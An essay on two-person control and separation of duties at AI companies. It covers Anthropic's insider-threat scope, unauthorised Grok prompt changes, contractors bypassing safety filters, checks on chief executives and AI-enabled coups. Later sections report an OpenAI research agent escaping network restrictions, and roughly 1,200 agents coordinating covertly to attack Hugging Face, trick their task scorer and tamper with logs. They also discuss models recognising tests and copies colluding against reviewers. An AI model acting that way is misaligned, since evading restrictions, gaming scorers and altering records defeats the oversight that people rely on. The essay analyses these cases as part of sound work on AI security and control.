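Two-party control applies to people who can request access to model weights. In May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic excluded those people from the threats that the standard was meant to withstand. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's public framework for managing catastrophic risks, had listed employees among the attackers in scope. Of these, the 14 May version kept only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It left out "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has "persistent access" to those systems or can request access for a limited time.

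So Anthropic had a control aimed partly at these insiders but didn't promise that it would be enough to stop them. This is defensible and more candid than claiming full protection. But it makes the definition of an insider important, because Anthropic's promise of protection doesn't extend to attacks by anyone who meets that definition.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude runs in many data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, their team could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights and adjust the access logs. A competent team could then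 extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic's approval system would not stop them, because they would take the weights without filing a request.

Habryka thought the exclusion didn't cover this case, since most readers would take "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He didn't think the choice was especially reckless, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He mainly objected that the policy's meaning didn't match its wording.

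Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He added that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. His reply is consistent with Anthropic's May report, which requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, protections against insider threats and approval for access to deployed models. According to Habryka, Clinton later said briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection.

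Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first gave a similar answer, that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current AI capability levels. He also pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broad reading of "insider". Habryka replied that the broad reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed the number was 50 to 100.

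Karnofsky then said he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process them. On his reading, Anthropic had, after all, promised to stop a data-centre manager who could reach the machines but wasn't authorised to use the weights. His impression was that it could, though he said he wasn't familiar with all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

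Whether he was right depends on how hard it is to extract weights from a machine one physically controls. Another participant in the discussion cited the Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Amazon's design goes further than a two-person rule, because two colluding operators have no more access than one. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper on secure data centres recommended measures that most of them hadn't adopted.

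Habryka seems to have the stronger argument about the wording, since even Karnofsky couldn't explain the policy's definition. The public evidence doesn't settle the technical question. A review of Amazon's design is reassuring about ordinary Amazon staff, but less so about a team with an executive's backing and weeks alone with the hardware. The review doesn't cover Google or Microsoft.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. But in February 2026 Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" and listed corporate espionage among the threats it protected against. It acknowledged that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections,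 and recommends that the whole industry eventually restrict insiders up to and including chief executives.

### Changing how a model behaves

An insider can influence a model's users without access to its weights. Most chatbots follow a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The prompt is ordinary text, and anyone who can edit it can change what the chatbot tells every user. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how easily this can happen.

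In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, but didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided the review.

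The software apparently allowed one person to make the February change alone. By May, xAI had a review process, but someone could still change the live prompt without going through it. Anderson noted the same gap in accounting systems.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that automated systems missed. The second is the actual two-person rule, and it should help if the software that runs Grok refuses any prompt without a recorded approval. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for bad instructions, but only if the published version is the one in use. And review can't help much when the company itself approves a bad change. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler, which xAI blamed on an update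 to its own code and not on a rogue employee.

Anthropic's code-review rules of May 2025, which apply to the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, address some of the same weaknesses. Some changes need additional reviews, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature made with its author's key, which makes it hard to pass off as somebody else's. Designated teams also own critical parts of the code. This brings code review closer to the nuclear requirement that the second person understand the task, since a reviewer from the right team is more likely to spot a harmful line than any colleague who happens to be free.

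These rules also protect the other controls. Without them, an engineer acting alone could raise the cap on outgoing data, or add an account that needs no approval, without anyone noticing. Anthropic reported that by February 2026, people reviewed the large majority of the significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure, with a Claude model as an additional reviewer, but only some of its research code. Where appropriate, the company also runs automatic tests to check that a change hasn't broken a security rule, such as a ban on two machines exchanging data. These tests aren't affected by fatigue or deference to a senior colleague, but they only catch problems that somebody thought to test for.

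Such rules might have stopped the May change to Grok if they had covered system prompts and if nobody could have altered the running system by another route. Anthropic's description doesn't mention system prompts. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, merging code into the version that the company deploys requires multi-party approval, and automated checks enforce the expected configuration of its research infrastructure, usually several times a day. Checks like these could undo a change that somebody made outside the normal process. But the post concerns research systems, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's instructions have the same protection.

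Companies also switch safeguards off for some users, which can be as harmful as a bad prompt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could reach one of the company's most capable models, Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Two-party control over the model weights was irrelevant because nobody took them. Requiring a second person to approve each unfiltered connection, and to renew that approval regularly, might have limited what the stolen key could do.

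An approver needs to see different things for different actions. Training data is especially hard to check, because nobody can read millions of documents, and a requester who picks the sample for review can leave out the bad ones. The table takes four actions at an AI company and applies the nuclear rule's test that each person must be able to recognise a wrong act.

| Action | What the approver must be able to check |
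|---|---|
| Exporting weights | Which model is leaving, where it is going, who controls the destination, and whether the job really needs a full copy |
| Editing a system prompt | The exact words added and removed, how the model's answers change on test questions, and whether the approved text is the one running |
| Altering training data | Where the new data came from, every addition and deletion in a log that the requester can't edit, and a sample that the approver has chosen |
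| Switching off safeguards | Which filters go off, for which accounts and until when, and what monitoring stays on |

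## Can it bind a chief executive, or AI systems that do staff work?

The nuclear two-person rule binds the crews who can launch a missile, but not the US president, who can order a strike without the agreement of anyone else, including the secretary of defence. The president reads a code from a card to prove their identity, and officers at a military command centre then send a coded order to the crews. These steps confirm that the order came from the president but don't test whether it makes sense.

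The president still can't launch nuclear weapons alone, because the president has the authority to order a launch but the crews have the ability to carry it out. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers would refuse an illegal order. But they might have only minutes to decide, and the military has not encouraged officers to doubt orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

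A chief executive also depends on other people to carry out orders, but can often change the rules those people work under. For example, an AI company might require two employees to approve any copying of model weights, and deny the chief executive an account on the systems that store them. The chief executive then couldn't copy the weights personally, but could still tell two employees to approve a copy, ask for an exception, or replace the head of security with someone more compliant. None of this would break the rule as written. Whether the rule binds the chief executive therefore depends on whether staff would refuse, and on whether anyone could protect them if they did.

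### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans

Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use their models to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on all employees and contractors, including the chief executive and "its most privileged technical employees". These engineers matter because they may be able to alter a model or switch off a log without authorization.

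This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

Anthropic now says it has reached the point at which the recommendation applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-sale filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The goals Anthropic published in May 2026 set a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards the new monitoring, so the company reported meeting the threshold before the monitoring was due.

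The recommendation could become more binding in two cases. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and to delay development if necessary. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match them. But Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds. The recommendation also allows "controls and/or monitoring", so a company might satisfy it without requiring anyone's approval in advance.

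Approval can prevent an act, whereas monitoring can only detect it. Detection is useful if someone can still stop or reverse the act, or if the fear of discovery deters it. In an incident at OpenAI, reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a research agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

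Unlike approval, monitoring doesn't hold up ordinary work. It can also reveal misconduct that nobody thought to require approval for, and two people who approve each other's requests still leave a record. But it works against a chief executive only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, go to at least one board member. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive.

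### Who can overrule management?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve its risk reports, the regular public assessments of how dangerous its models are. Joint approval resembles two-person control. The officer is a member of staff, however, and if the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the second approval may be little more of a check than approval by the Barings back-office staff who answered to Leeson.

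The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides more separation. Anthropic set up the Trust to choose some of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. On 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers for risk reports, and to request a review. The approval makes reviewers more independent, because a company that picks its own reviewer can choose a friendly one. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there.

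| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic approves a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust receive it afterwards |
| Anthropic proceeds largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must both approve |
| Anthropic chooses an outside reviewer | Anthropic | Trust must approve; board gives advice |
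| Anthropic changes its policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Trust gives advice |
| OpenAI sets safeguards for a frontier model | OpenAI's leadership | Safety Advisory Group recommends; board committee oversees |

The Trust's veto covers who reviews a report, and the reviewer has no veto over the model, but a reviewer can still embarrass the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the automated-research threshold already. According to Zinner, METR also thought the public report understated how much research had sped up. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent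 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised the February version of the policy because Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. The Trust's new powers address part of this criticism, but an outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Anthropic's November announcement was based on future models, so it may not have met the first condition.

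Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. He is largely right, although the chief executive can't change it alone. The board must approve changes but only has to consult the Trust, so it could take back the Trust's power over reviewers without the Trust's agreement. This is less likely because the trustees influence who sits on the board.

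OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before each move to wider use. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, may check these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, so the group lacks the veto that a second keyholder would have. The board committee is more independent, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

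Even a board with clear legal authority to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to use it if employees side with the executive, because the board can't run the company without them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

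### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

OpenAI's employees could restore their chief executive because the company needed them, and they could have used the same power to stop him. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that this dependence on other people is one of the main protections against a small group seizing a country, and that AI could remove it.

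The argument starts from how people have taken power in the past. Someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and many others to at least stand aside, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade those people.

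Suppose each person a plot needs has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. A plot that needs 50 people then has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of succeeding. If AI reduces the number to three, the chance rises to 0.95³, or about 86%. Real people influence one another, so a single public refusal may end a large plot, or early obedience may lead the rest to comply. But a plot with only three participants still has far fewer people who might object.

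Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to them before the government or armed forces adopt those systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers. Secret loyalty is the hardest of these for separation of duties to prevent, because an army might divide control of its AI systems among many officers without knowing that all the systems would obey someone else.

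They recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee its developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is a form of separation of duties between companies. A loyalty hidden in one supplier's model wouldn't automatically be in another's, and the second model could help detect it.

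The argument is more immediate inside an AI company than in an army, because software can already take over much of a researcher's work, whereas replacing soldiers would also require large numbers of machines. In its share-sale filing, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic warns that as AI speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes". But replacing people with AI needn't weaken resistance. An AI system that reliably refused to help with a coup might be harder to bribe or frighten than the employee it replaced. That depends on who can retrain it and whether anyone else would notice the retraining.

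The usual objection to requiring a second person's approval for a chief executive's decisions is that it causes delay. A president facing incoming missiles may have no time to consult anyone. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have therefore proposed a law that would require Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but would leave retaliation to the president. AI companies rarely face deadlines that short. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 to investigate the chatbot incident, so it can evidently wait a day for a second approval. In an emergency, a company could let any one of several people stop a model but require two to restart it.

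Anthropic makes a stronger version of the objection, that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a reason to doubt long pauses by one company, but a weak reason to oppose requiring a second signature to copy weights or remove a model's safeguards.

Deadlock is a more serious difficulty, because nothing changes if two approvers disagree. That is fine when the request is to export a model but dangerous when it is to fix a security flaw. A two-of-three rule would reduce the problem, as would a time limit after which the board decides. Someone with the power to halt work alone could also use it repeatedly to win an unrelated argument, so halts might need a time limit too.

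The hardest question is who appoints the second party. An approver whom the chief executive can choose and dismiss adds little, but anyone else who makes the appointment may have their own interests too. The rule doesn't require a perfectly trustworthy person at the top, as long as no one person controls both approvers. A government official could serve as the second party, but Davidson and colleagues also worry about heads of government, so giving officials sole control would only move the problem.

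Outside evaluators are another possible check. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include evaluators working inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in OpenAI's own programme. These evaluators don't owe their careers to the chief executive the way employees do. Without a law, however, a company can end the arrangement, and evaluators can't prevent an act unless it needs their approval, however much they can see.

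### AI systems as insiders and approvers

AI systems now have access that would make a person an insider. According to 日本時事新聞, once OpenAI allows staff to use a new model for everyday work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. It therefore makes sense to borrow methods from personnel security, such as vetting people before they start, limiting their access and continuing to check their behaviour.

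AI models are easier to vet than job applicants in one respect, because a developer can repeat a test thousands of times. OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how a new model would behave. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. A mistake also has wider effects than wrongly clearing one person, because every copy of a wrongly cleared model gets in.

For the same reason, two copies of one model are not two independent parties. Suppose a model that reviews code misses 1% of harmful changes. Two reviewers with independent errors would both miss a harmful change 0.01% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss it about 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. If they share every weakness, the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies sometimes give different answers, so a second one can catch a random error.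 It offers much less protection against a deceptive instruction, or against a false belief or harmful goal that both copies acquired in training.

A comparison system like ISE-T would also be weaker, because two copies of a model with the same goal might well plant the same back door, so their work would match. Collusion is also easier between copies, because a model's own response is good evidence of how its copy would respond, whereas a human plotter has to guess which colleague would agree and risks being reported.

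AI agents have already cooperated where their developer meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents in separate isolated environments used the board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They worked together to trick the software that scored their task, and tried to tamper with logs.

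The incident shows that giving agents separate environments isn't enough to make them independent. It doesn't prove that an AI reviewer would conspire with the AI whose work it was checking, because these agents were all attempting a hacking test and none had the job of approving another's actions. The attempts to alter logs matter for any plan that relies on monitoring, because the monitored system must not be able to change the records.

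Companies use AI to check AI. OpenAI normally requires staff who use its coding agent to run Auto-Review, which sends actions it judges risky back to the user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Such a review may find mistakes that people missed, but it can't count as an independent opinion. Anthropic warns that AI may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that people should then consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

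Using a model from another developer would remove some shared weaknesses, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. A human approver is more independent of the model, but may not understand the work or have time to read it, and would then fail the nuclear rule's test of being able to recognise a wrong act. One compromise is to have AI review the many routine changes and people review the few that nobody could reverse, such as sending model weights outside the company.

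An AI approver would have one advantage over a human employee in checking a chief executive, because it has no career to protect. But someone decides its training and instructions. If the chief executive can change either without another person's agreement, they control both their own approval and the AI's.
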